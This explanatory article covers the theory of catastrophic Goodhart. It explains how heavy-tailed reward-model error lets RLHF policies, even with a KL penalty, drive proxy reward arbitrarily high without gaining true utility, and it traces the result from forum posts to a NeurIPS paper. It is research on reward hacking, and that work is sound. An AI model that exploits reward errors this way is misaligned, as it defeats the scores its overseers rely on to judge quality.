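# Heavy-tailed reward error and KL penalties: how an argument moved from forum posts to a NeurIPS paper

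## Proxy rewards, KL penalties and heavy tails

Catastrophic Goodhart is a failure of training against an imperfect measure in which the measured score grows without limit, while the quality the designers wanted ends no higher than before training. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which people usually quote in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this failure is possible in the standard method for fine-tuning language models on human judgments, even though the method includes a penalty meant to prevent such failures. Whether it is possible depends on how rare very large errors in the score are.

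Two of the three authors, Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, had first made the argument in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where much informal research on AI safety appears. That version covered a much simpler kind of optimization, which discards every outcome that scores below a threshold and involves no penalty or training. The later result also rests on different assumptions.

### Training against a learned reward

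Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that already writes fluent text, called the base policy. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions, and for a language model an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The base policy writes responses to a set of prompts, people judge which responses are better, and a second network, the reward model, is trained on those judgments to give any response a numerical score. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards the kinds of response that scored well. Developers use a reward model so that people don't need to read each response at this stage.

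The score is the proxy reward, U. What the designers want more of is the true utility, V, which nobody can measure directly at that scale. The error X is the difference between them, so that

U = X + V.

Splitting U into V and X requires no assumptions, because X is defined as U minus V. If a response is worth 1 and the reward model gives it 4, the error X is 3. Only a further claim about how X behaves, such as that it is statistically independent of V, is a substantive assumption.

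All three quantities vary from response to response. The "distribution of the error" is the distribution of X over responses drawn from the base policy. Kwa and Thomas usually set the average true utility of the base policy to zero, so if V goes to 0, the optimization did not improve true utility on average. It does not mean that the model became worthless.

A proxy reward always contains some error, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to insufficient data and the biases of human judges, among other causes. As an example of what this error can lead to, they cite a 2016 report by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, on an agent that learned to score highly in a racing game without ever completing the course.

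### The KL penalty

A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data, so the further training moves the policy from the base policy, the less reason there is to trust the scores. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that past a certain distance, true utility falls as training raises the proxy reward, an effect they called overoptimization. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the base policy.

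The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy π and a base policy π₀, summing over all possible responses y, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose the base policy answers yes and no equally often, and the trained policy answers yes 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and infinite if the trained policy can produce an output the base policy never would.

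The formula weights each response by its new probability, and the ratio of new to old probability enters only through its logarithm. KL divergence can therefore stay small even when a rare event becomes enormously more frequent, provided the event stays fairly rare. Suppose the base policy produces some type of response once in a million tries, and the new policy produces it once in a hundred, with the proportions among all other responses unchanged. That type has become 10,000 times more likely, yet the divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of the figure for the yes-and-no example.

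RLHF with a KL penalty then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward under the trained policy and β is a positive number that sets the price. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one lets it roam. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target value.

Reinforcement learning used KL terms before RLHF, but for a different reason. Many algorithms estimate how good an action is from data that a slightly older policy collected, and limiting the divergence between the two policies keeps those estimates usable. Kwa and colleagues argue that in RLHF the estimates are accurate anyway, and that the penalty mainly serves to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Their theorems cast doubt on whether it can limit that damage.

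When the penalized objective has a best policy, it has a simple form:

π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β).

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. When β is 1, a response that scores 3 points higher than another has its probability relative to the other multiplied by e³, about 20. Halving β raises the factor to about 400. The new weights can be normalized into a probability distribution only if the average of e^(U/β) under the base policy is finite, which depends on the tail of U.

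### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a random quantity X is the probability P(X > x), seen as a function of x. Only the right-hand tail matters here, because the danger lies in errors that make a response look far better than it is. X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, however small,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

X is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. It is light-tailed if its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential, so the exponential distribution counts as light-tailed. If U is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(U/β) is infinite for every β, so exponential tilting does not give a valid distribution.

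| Distribution | P(X > 5) | P(X > 10) | P(X > 20) | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.0000003 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | light |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | light |
| Lognormal (log X is standard normal) | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.0014 | heavy |
| Pareto, P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | heavy |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 makes an exponential variable about 22,000 times less likely to exceed it, and a Pareto variable only four times less likely. The lognormal tail falls at a rate between the two. It starts above this Pareto distribution's tail and is below it by 20, but it eventually falls more slowly than any exponential with a fixed rate.

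Some of the results need a slightly stronger property. X is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

The 2 is there because either draw could be the large one. Wealth behaves like a subexponential quantity, so if two strangers own two billion dollars between them, almost certainly one is a billionaire and the other is not. Height does not behave this way, and if two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are tall. For the exponential distribution in the table, the ratio is 1 + x, which is 21 at x = 20 and keeps growing, because two middling draws can share a large total in so many ways. The lognormal and Pareto distributions are both subexponential, as are distributions whose tails fall like e^(−√x). Some heavy-tailed distributions fail the condition, but they take some effort to construct.

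Strictly speaking, no reward model on a real language model can have a heavy-tailed score. A model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many inputs, so its scores are bounded. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. The theorems therefore apply to real models only approximately, and how good the approximation is has to be measured.

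### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of Goodhart's law, two of which matter for this argument. In regressional Goodhart, the result falls short of the proxy score because selecting for a high score also selects for error. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy fails because it relates to the goal differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones.

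Regressional Goodhart is usually mild. Suppose true utility V and error X are independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among outcomes with a proxy reward of 4, the average true utility is 2. Half of the score is error on average, but outcomes with higher scores are still better on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact measure. They illustrate extremal Goodhart with an instrument for measuring wind speed that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The relationship between the reading and the true wind speed changes in those winds, so knowing the instrument's errors in a breeze would not help predict the change.

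The catastrophic Goodhart described in the 2023 posts is the extreme case of regressional Goodhart, in which, in the limit, a high score is due entirely to error rather than quality. Whether this happens in practice is a separate question. The theorems would explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured if independent, heavy-tailed error caused it, but if reward models fail because high-scoring text is unlike their training data, the tail of the error may have little to do with the failure. When Kwa first announced the idea, a researcher who had worked on the overoptimization measurements replied that extremal Goodhart, or some other error that is not independent, seemed a much more likely cause.

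### Best-of-n and threshold selection

Developers can also optimize against a reward model without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This also moves the distribution of responses away from the base policy, by an amount they can calculate exactly.

Replace each response's score by its rank q, the fraction of base-policy responses that score lower. If ties never occur, q is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The highest of n independent draws has density n·qⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

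KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log q].

For the highest of n draws, the average of log q is −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, because only the samples' ranks matter. The distance is 0.19 nats for best-of-2, 1.4 for best-of-10 and 3.6 for best-of-100. It grows slowly after that, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per response kept. If samples tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the distance.

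Threshold selection, the model used in the 2023 posts, keeps only outcomes whose proxy reward is at least t. If a fraction p of the base policy's responses passes, the KL divergence is log(1/p), so keeping the top 1% gives 4.6 nats, about one more than best-of-100. The two procedures are similar, and a KL penalty may behave similarly too. In notes from the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference, Kwa mentions an information theorist who saw good theoretical reasons for KL divergence and best-of-n to behave similarly.

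### From a forum comment to a conference paper

The argument first appeared publicly in a short LessWrong comment that predates the 2023 posts. In it Kwa planned a post titled "Heavy-tailed error implies hackable proxy", reported spending about five person-days with Drake Thomas on a messy, unfinished proof, and asked whether statisticians already knew the result. Thomas (2023) set out the intuition in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* on 9 May 2023, and a second post with the proofs followed that month. Both posts were about threshold selection. The extension to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty came a year later, in a post of 15 May 2024. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, helped write the paper and see it through peer review. A workshop version went to ICML in Vienna in July 2024, and the preprint came out on 19 July. Kwa and colleagues issued a revised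 version on 8 November and presented the poster on 11 December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker with roots in the effective altruism movement, funded the work. It gave a retroactive grant for Kwa and Thomas's initial work and further grants for the new theory and experiments that turned the posts into a paper.

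## The 2023 result: selecting above a threshold

In the 2023 posts, Thomas and Kwa treat optimization as the threshold selection described above. They study how the average true utility of the outcomes that pass, E[V | X + V ≥ t], changes as the threshold t rises.

Thomas starts with the case where V and X are both normal, in which harder selection always brings more true utility. This case seemed to refute Thomas's earlier reading of Goodhart's law, that optimizing any imperfect proxy hard enough fails, but the refutation depends on the normal distribution.

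### Neyman's noisy trials

Four days earlier, Neyman had found a similar effect in an imagined series of medical trials (*How much do you believe your results?*, 2023). The treatments' true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and each trial reports a treatment's true quality plus independent normal noise.

Neyman then makes the size of the noise uncertain. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, expected quality falls over a middle range of scores, because a higher score in that range makes it much more likely that the trial was a noisy one. Expected quality rises again beyond that range. If the standard deviation instead follows a lognormal distribution, expected quality peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, then falls and does not rise again.

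The difference arises because a mixture of two normal distributions is still light-tailed, while normal noise with a lognormal standard deviation is heavy-tailed. Thomas, who had given Neyman feedback on the essay, wrote the LessWrong post independently but called it something of a sequel.

### Compromise or all of one

To see why the tails matter, suppose X and V are independent and each has a density proportional to exp(−|x|^c). The joint density at (x, v) then depends only on |x|^c + |v|^c and increases as that sum decreases.

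A proxy reward of exactly 100 can be split evenly between its two components, X and V, or come entirely from one of them. If the components are independent and each has density proportional to exp(−|x|^c), the split with the smaller value of |X|^c + |V|^c is likelier. With c = 2, which is a normal distribution, the even split gives 50² + 50² = 5,000 and the one-component score gives 100² = 10,000, so the even split is likelier by a factor of e^5000. With c = 1/2, the even split gives 2√50, about 14.1, and the one-component score gives √100 = 10, so the one-component score is likelier by a factor of about 63. At c = 1, every split gives 100, and all are equally likely. In Thomas's plots of X against V, the lines of equal density switch from convex to concave at c = 1.

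By symmetry, V makes up half the total on average in all these cases. With c = 2, nearly every outcome that passes a high threshold is half quality and half error. With c = 1/2, half of the passing outcomes are excellent, and the rest are ordinary outcomes with an enormous error.

Small advantages therefore matter a lot when the tails are heavy. Thomas keeps c = 1/2 but shrinks V, so that the same amount of selection yields half as much V as X. P(X > 100) is then about 46 times P(V > 100), and at a threshold of 400 the ratio is about 2,800. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the outcomes that pass have a large error, and their average V falls back towards its starting value.

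### The two theorems

The second post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, followed on 15 May 2023 and gave precise conditions. Its two results later became Theorems 5 and 6 of the NeurIPS paper. Both assume that X and V are independent.

Theorem 5 concerns heavy-tailed error. Suppose that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential;
- for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V].

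The last condition allows V to be heavy-tailed but requires its tail to be lighter than X's by more than a linear factor.

Theorem 6 concerns light-tailed error. Suppose that

- P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞;
- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] → ∞.

The condition on X is slightly stronger than requiring its tail to fall faster than every exponential, because it also rules out tails that fall in large, widely spaced jumps. V's tail can have any shape. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already proved a special case in an appendix to their paper on overoptimization, for normal V and error that is either normal or confined to a narrow range. Thomas and Kwa credit that lemma and generalize what follows from it.

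If V has a much heavier tail than X, Theorem 5 applies with the two swapped. As the threshold rises, the average error then returns to its starting value, and selection acts almost entirely on true utility.

### An example with numbers

Let V be standard normal. Its density φ satisfies φ′(v) = −vφ(v), and integrating by parts gives a convenient formula:

E[V | U ≥ t] = f(t) / P(U ≥ t),

where f is the density of the proxy reward U. The right-hand side is the hazard rate of U, the rate at which scores that have reached t stop there. Three kinds of error give the following averages for V.

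| Error X | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard normal | 1.75 | 2.68 | 5.10 | 50.01 |

For large t, the power-law row is close to 3/t and the normal row is close to t/2. Moderate selection still helps when the error follows a power law. A threshold of 3, which is close to the best, keeps about a tenth of all outcomes, and their average true utility is well above the starting mean of zero. As the threshold rises further, that average falls back toward zero.

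The columns reflect different amounts of selection. About one outcome in a million passes a threshold of 100 with power-law error, but fewer than one in 10^1000 pass with normal error, so nobody could ever select that hard. A fairer comparison keeps the top millionth in both cases. The average true utility is then about 3.5 with normal error and 0.03 with power-law error.

### Why heavy-tailed error wins

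The proof of Theorem 5 compares how much the filter favours different values of V. For an outcome with true utility v to pass, its error must be at least t − v. Define the weight

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t),

which is how much likelier such an outcome is to pass than one with true utility zero. Because X and V are independent, the average after selection is

E[V | X + V ≥ t] = ∫ v·f_V(v)·Q(v) dv / ∫ f_V(v)·Q(v) dv,

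where f_V is the density of V. If Q were 1 everywhere, selection would change nothing. With the 1/x³ tail and t = 10, an outcome with V = 1 has a weight of 1.37. At t = 100 its weight is only 1.03, so the filter barely distinguishes it from an outcome worth zero. With normal error, by contrast, its weight at t = 10 is already about 15,000.

The rest of the proof has to show that values of V outside the ordinary range don't change this. Thomas and Kwa choose a cutoff h(t) that grows without limit, but slowly enough that P(X > t − h(t)) / P(X > t) tends to 1. Every subexponential distribution allows such a cutoff. For the 1/x³ tail, h(t) = √t works. They then split the numerator into four regions.

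- **V below −h(t).** These outcomes are very bad and need an even larger error to pass. Their weight is at most 1, and because V has a finite mean, they contribute less and less to the average as h(t) grows.
- **V between −h(t) and h(t).** Almost all of V's probability lies here. By the choice of h, the weight Q tends to 1 across the whole region, so the filter leaves the distribution of V nearly unchanged. This step uses the flatness of X's tail.
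- **V between h(t) and t − h(t).** Here V and X are both fairly large. Two draws from a subexponential distribution almost never share a large total in this way. V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t, which makes such outcomes rarer still by at least that factor. Since V is below t in this region, its size cannot make up for their rarity.
- **V above t − h(t).** True utility alone brings the outcome close to the threshold or past it. Such outcomes contribute roughly t · P(V > t), plus a similar term for values beyond t, and the tail condition with p > 1 makes both negligible next to P(X > t).

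The same division shows that the denominator tends to 1, so the ratio tends to E[V].

The region with the highest V also shows why it is not enough for V to have a slightly lighter tail than X. Suppose P(X > x) = 1/x³ and P(V > v) = 1/v^3.5, both for values of at least 1. At a threshold of t = 10,000, a large V causes the high score in only about 1% of the outcomes that pass. But V is at least about 10,000 in each of those, so the average true utility is about 140. This average grows without bound as t increases, even though V is ordinary in nearly all the outcomes that pass.

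### Why light-tailed error loses

Theorem 6 has a much shorter proof. Pick any number c and compare outcomes with V below c to outcomes with V above c + 1. An outcome in the lower group needs an error of at least t − c to pass. In the upper group, t − c − 1 is always enough. The odds of finding a lower-group outcome rather than an upper-group one after selection are therefore at most

[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

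The first factor tends to zero by assumption, and the second is fixed and finite because V has no upper bound. Selection therefore eliminates the lower group in the limit. Selection also never reduces the lower group's average below its starting value, so that group can't keep the overall average down. The average of V must eventually reach at least c, and since c was arbitrary, it goes to infinity.

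### Exponential error and bounded goals

Neither theorem covers exponential error, for which P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) stays fixed. In the exponential row of the table, the average rises to 1 and stops there.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out a case in which quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and error is exponential. Exponential error is memoryless, meaning that however much error an outcome needed to pass the threshold, the excess follows the same distribution. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it further does not change the average quality of the outcomes that pass. That average is 0.58 if the mean error is 1, and 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1. The size of the error therefore affects the limit in this boundary case, whereas in Theorems 5 and 6 only the tails matter.

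In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the result for best-of-n sampling when true utility is bounded and independent of the error. As n grows, average true utility approaches the top of its range if the error is normal, and returns to its starting mean if the error has one of the usual heavy-tailed distributions. With Laplace (two-sided exponential) error, it levels off in between, at the mean of V after exponential tilting, where the scale of the error plays the role that β plays in the KL-penalized optimum.

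El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the error follows a power law, the proxy is also misleading among the outcomes that pass the threshold, where quality and score are negatively correlated. A low-quality outcome needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law the expected overshoot is proportional to the error needed. Poor outcomes that pass therefore tend to exceed the threshold by more than good ones do.

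For lognormal error they had only numerical estimates, whose reliability they questioned. These showed average quality rising, falling and then rising again. Lognormal error is subexponential and a bounded V has no tail, so by Theorem 5 the average must eventually return to its starting value, even if it does rise a second time.

### Can selection do worse than nothing?

If the error is independent of true utility V, the average true utility of the selected outcomes can fall from its peak, but never below E[V]. Thomas set this as an exercise for readers, and the appendix gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, an outcome passes if V is at least t − x. Cutting off the low end of a distribution cannot lower its mean, so the outcomes that pass have an average V of at least E[V]. This is true for every x, so it is also true on average.

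Without independence there is no such floor, even if the error averages zero at every level of true utility. In the appendix's example, V has density ½e^(−|v|). Outcomes with positive V have no error. For negative V, the error is v² − v or its negative with equal probability, so the evaluator is unbiased but very noisy about bad outcomes. When the error is positive, the proxy reward is v + (v² − v) = v².

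An outcome can therefore reach a threshold of 100 in two ways. Its true utility can be at least 100, which has probability ½e^(−100), or its true utility can be −10 or lower and the coin flip favorable, which has probability ¼e^(−10). The second case is far more common, so the average true utility of the selected outcomes is −11. As the threshold t grows, this average goes to minus infinity.

The errors in this example become enormous as V falls, so the post included a further exercise, to find an example where the variance of the error is at most 1 at every level of V. A construction by El-Mhamdi and Hoang solves it. Their error has mean zero and the same small variance at every V, but its power-law tail gets slightly heavier as V falls. Strong selection then favours the outcomes with the heaviest error tails, which are the worst ones. The average still goes to minus infinity, but very slowly,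 roughly as the square root of log t.

### Advice for alignment plans

Thomas applies the theorems to a plan for getting alignment research out of an unaligned AI system. One model of the plan is to draw 10,000-bit documents at random and keep only those that human raters score highly. V is the real quality of a proposal and X is the raters' error. The plan needs the error not to be heavy-tailed if V is light-tailed, and not to be much heavier-tailed than V if V is heavy-tailed. Nobody knows which kind of tail V has, so it is safer to make the error light-tailed. To the extent that the model holds, much of the alignment problem becomes finding a safe evaluator whose errors are light-tailed and who can judge very complicated plans.

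These requirements apply to unlimited selection. In the numerical example, keeping the top tenth of outcomes was still worthwhile with power-law error, and a developer who knew where the peak was could stop there. But finding the peak requires some knowledge of V, which the developer cannot measure at scale. Thomas also warns against using normal distributions as the default model, because most real quantities have much heavier tails.

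Thomas acknowledges that the model rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that optimization resembles filtering. But training has its own biases, and Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimization. The second assumption, which readers also questioned, is that error is independent of quality. Ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are harder to evaluate, so their errors should be larger. Some very good plans may instead be easier to check, as a formal proof is.

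The post's final advice allows for these exceptions. Anyone who plans to have an AI generate proposals and then select among them should have a reason to believe that the evaluator's errors are light-tailed or that training on feedback differs importantly from filtering, or be able to explain why dependence between error and quality would help. Light tails alone are not enough, because Theorem 6 also requires the error to be independent of V, and Kwa and colleagues give an example in which unbiased, light-tailed error that depends on V eliminates the gain.

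## The 2024 result: a KL penalty does not bound heavy-tailed reward

A KL penalty penalizes distance from the base policy but, unlike threshold selection, rules out no response in advance. The 2024 argument therefore starts with how far the average of U can rise for a given KL divergence from the base policy. If U is heavy-tailed, the average can rise without limit, however small the divergence.

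### Theorem 1: a large mean for almost no divergence

Suppose U has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for any M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution with a mean above M whose KL divergence from the original distribution is less than ε.

The proof builds such a distribution. Take the starting mean to be zero, pick a target c and a high score t, and let q be the probability that the base policy scores above t. Now raise that probability to p = c/t. To do this, multiply the probability of every response above t by p/q, and the probability of every other response by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The new mean is

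p · E[U | U > t] + (1 − p) · E[U | U ≤ t].

Responses above t score more than t on average, so the first term exceeds (c/t) · t = c. The second term tends to zero as t grows, because removing the tail above t changes a finite mean less and less. The mean therefore rises by at least about c.

The ratio of new to old probability takes only two values, so the KL divergence is

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

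The second term vanishes as p does. The first is at most p · log(1/q), so the cost is about

(c/t) · log(1/q).

The KL divergence now depends on how log(1/q) compares with t. For a heavy tail, e^(a·t) · q goes to infinity for every a > 0, so log(1/q) is eventually smaller than a·t, and the KL divergence is eventually smaller than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero. For an exponential tail with mean 1, log(1/q) equals t, and the KL divergence stays near c.

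With c = 10, the construction has the following costs in nats.

| Tail P(U > t) | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 | Gain in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | about 15 |
| e^(−√t) | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 10 to 12 |
| e^(−t) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Standard normal | 500 | 5,000 | 5 million | 10 |

The power law gains 15 rather than 10 because its responses above t average 1.5t. At t = 1,000,000 the new policy differs noticeably from the base policy in one response in 100,000. Someone who read a thousand of its responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one.

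The target c can also grow with t. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a Student t-distribution whose tail falls like 1/t³. They raise the probability of scores above t to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t, so the mean grows roughly like 1.5 · t^0.2 while the divergence still shrinks to zero.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about selection. Given n values drawn from a distribution with tail e^(−x^θ), where θ is below 1, a selection rule picks the largest with probability c/log n and otherwise picks one at random. The information the choice carries about the values, measured by KL divergence, stays bounded, but the mean of the chosen value grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1). As in Theorem 1, a rare event contributes its full size to the mean but only a logarithm to the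 divergence.

However, a small divergence does not always produce a large reward. For the 1/t³ tail, best-of-2 sampling moves 0.19 nats from the base policy and raises the average score by 0.3. The construction at t = 1,000 moves slightly less but raises the average by 15. Zhang and colleagues proved that the reward from best-of-n sampling grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ) for tails like the one in their example, and they conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem. Their bound applies to the proxy reward and does not show that true utility improves.

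The formula for the KL divergence needed to gain reward is also useful when rewards have a maximum, as they do in any real model. If a response has base probability q and scores R more than average, producing it often enough to raise the average reward by one point requires a KL divergence of roughly log(1/q)/R nats. If q is e^(−2000), the response would have to score 20,000 above average for that divergence to be a tenth of a nat. For a real reward model, the required divergence therefore falls only if R grows faster than log(1/q) as responses become less probable.

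### Theorem 2: light tails limit the gain

Theorem 2 is the converse. If a quantity V is light-tailed under the base policy Q, then every policy within a fixed KL divergence of Q has a bounded average V, and as the divergence goes to zero, that average approaches μ, the average under Q.

The cleanest proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function h whose exponential has a finite average under Q, and any other distribution P,

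E_P[h] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[e^h].

To see why, tilt Q by e^h and call the result Q_h. Expanding the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P ‖ Q_h) = KL(P ‖ Q) − E_P[h] + log E_Q[e^h],

and a KL divergence is never negative. Now put h = λ(V − μ) for some λ > 0 and divide by λ:

E_P[V] − μ ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)/λ + ψ(λ)/λ, where ψ(λ) = log E_Q[e^(λ(V − μ))].

If V is light-tailed, ψ(λ) is finite for some positive λ, and the right-hand side gives a bound for every P. The limit follows by letting λ go to zero more slowly than the divergence, for instance with λ = √KL. Both terms then vanish, because ψ(λ)/λ tends to zero with λ. If V is heavy-tailed, ψ(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality gives no bound.

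The bound has a simple form when V has tails like a normal distribution's, meaning that ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. The right-hand side is then at most KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ. Substituting gives

E_P[V] − μ ≤ σ√(2 · KL).

With σ = 1, a KL limit of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 points, and a limit of 50 nats allows at most 10. Shifting a normal distribution achieves these gains exactly, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The c/t construction is very inefficient for a normal reward, since in the table it uses at least 500 nats for a gain that needs only 50.

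Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives this bound and notes that a better training algorithm cannot break it, because the bound depends only on the reward's tail under the base policy. Earlier experiments had found that reward gains grow roughly with the square root of the divergence. For tails closer to exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the divergence, so the possible gain eventually grows linearly. For an exponential reward with mean 1, a gain of g requires a divergence of at least g − log(1 + g) nats, so a gain of 10 points requires at least 7.6 nats.

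In the printed proof of Theorem 2, Kwa and colleagues instead use Lagrange multipliers to find the distribution with a given mean that has the smallest KL divergence from Q. This distribution is an exponential tilt of Q, and they state that its mean is finite whenever V is light-tailed. That is not quite right for exponential tails, where the tilt exists only up to a certain strength. The Donsker–Varadhan argument avoids this problem.

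The statement also needs V to have a light left-hand tail, because a light right-hand tail stops the average of V from rising but not from falling. If the left-hand tail is heavy, Theorem 1 applies to −V, and some policies very close to the base policy have an arbitrarily bad average V.

### Theorem 3: from scores to text

Theorem 1 concerns the distribution of a score, but a language model controls the probability of the next token given the text so far, and the KL penalty applies to those probabilities. Theorem 3 shows that a language model can imitate the construction in Theorem 1.

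Kwa and colleagues describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. The state is the text so far. The theorem requires two properties:

- Transitions are deterministic. Choosing a token adds that token to the text, and chance plays no further part.
- The return depends only on the final state. The reward model scores the finished text.

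The proof first reweights complete texts, multiplying the probability of every text that scores above t by p/q and the probability of every other text by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions over texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over scores. Theorem 1 already shows that this divergence can be made as small as required.

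It remains to find a policy that writes texts with these probabilities. After any beginning s, let the policy choose token a with probability

(new probability of texts that begin with s followed by a) / (new probability of texts that begin with s).

Multiplying these conditional probabilities along a text gives the text's new probability. The divergence for complete texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the average per token is no larger than the total.

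The resulting policy writes normally unless it happens to produce the start of a text with very high reward, which it then usually finishes. Suppose that only one text scores above a million, that it is 18 tokens long, and that the base policy has a one-in-ten chance of choosing each of its tokens after the previous ones. Its base probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and the construction raises it to 10⁻⁵. The first token's probability barely changes. But if the new policy writes the first five tokens, which the base policy does about once in 100,000 tries, it chooses the sixth with probability 0.55, then the seventh with probability 0.92 and the eighth with probability 0.99.

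Deterministic transitions matter because the policy has to be able to produce any distribution over outcomes. An agent that buys lottery tickets can buy more of them, but it cannot make a winning number more likely, so it cannot reweight its outcomes by how much they pay. Text generation meets the condition because the model chooses every token and nothing else affects the score.

### Corollary 1: high proxy reward, no gain in true utility

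Corollary 1 combines the three theorems to show how catastrophic Goodhart can occur under a KL penalty. Suppose the true utility V is light-tailed, but the error X makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed. Theorem 3 implies that there are policies whose average proxy reward goes to infinity while their divergence from the base policy goes to zero. Theorem 2 implies that these policies' average true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's.

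In the table's example, V is standard normal and U has a tail close to 1/t³. At t = 1,000,000, the construction raises the average proxy reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The bound √(2 · KL) limits the gain in average true utility to 0.024. At t = 1,000, the limit is about 0.55.

Unlike the 2023 threshold theorems, the corollary doesn't require X and V to be independent. Even if the highest-scoring responses were also the best ones, they would be too rare under these policies to improve the average of a light-tailed V by much.

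If V is also heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to it as well as to U, so a policy with almost no divergence might have an enormous average true utility. It might also have none, or a very negative one if V's left tail is heavy too. To predict which, we would need to know how V and X depend on each other and how the optimizer chooses among policies. Heavy-tailed utility is plausible, since Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns, which would be the true objective of a system that trades stocks.

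### Theorem 4: independent error with light tails

Theorem 4 is the positive result. If X and V are light-tailed and V has no upper bound, the average true utility of the best policy under a KL penalty goes to infinity as the penalty's weight β goes to zero.

With independence, the result is easy to derive. The best policy tilts the base policy by e^(U/β), and since U = X + V,

e^(U/β) = e^(X/β) · e^(V/β).

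If X and V are independent under the base policy, their joint density is a product, and so is the tilted density:

[f_X(x) · e^(x/β)] · [f_V(v) · e^(v/β)], up to a constant.

The error and the true utility therefore remain independent after training, and V has the distribution it would have had with the same β and an error-free reward model. If V is standard normal before training, its average after training is 1/β.

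For other distributions, the comparison that proved Theorem 6 works again. For any number c, tilting multiplies the odds of V < c against V > c + 1 by at most e^(−1/β). This factor goes to zero as β does, so the average of V eventually exceeds c.

Error still lowers the true utility the policy achieves, because some of its divergence goes toward raising X. With a perfect reward and standard normal V, a divergence of 10 nats gives an average true utility of 4.5. If the reward has independent standard normal error, the same divergence gives 3.2.

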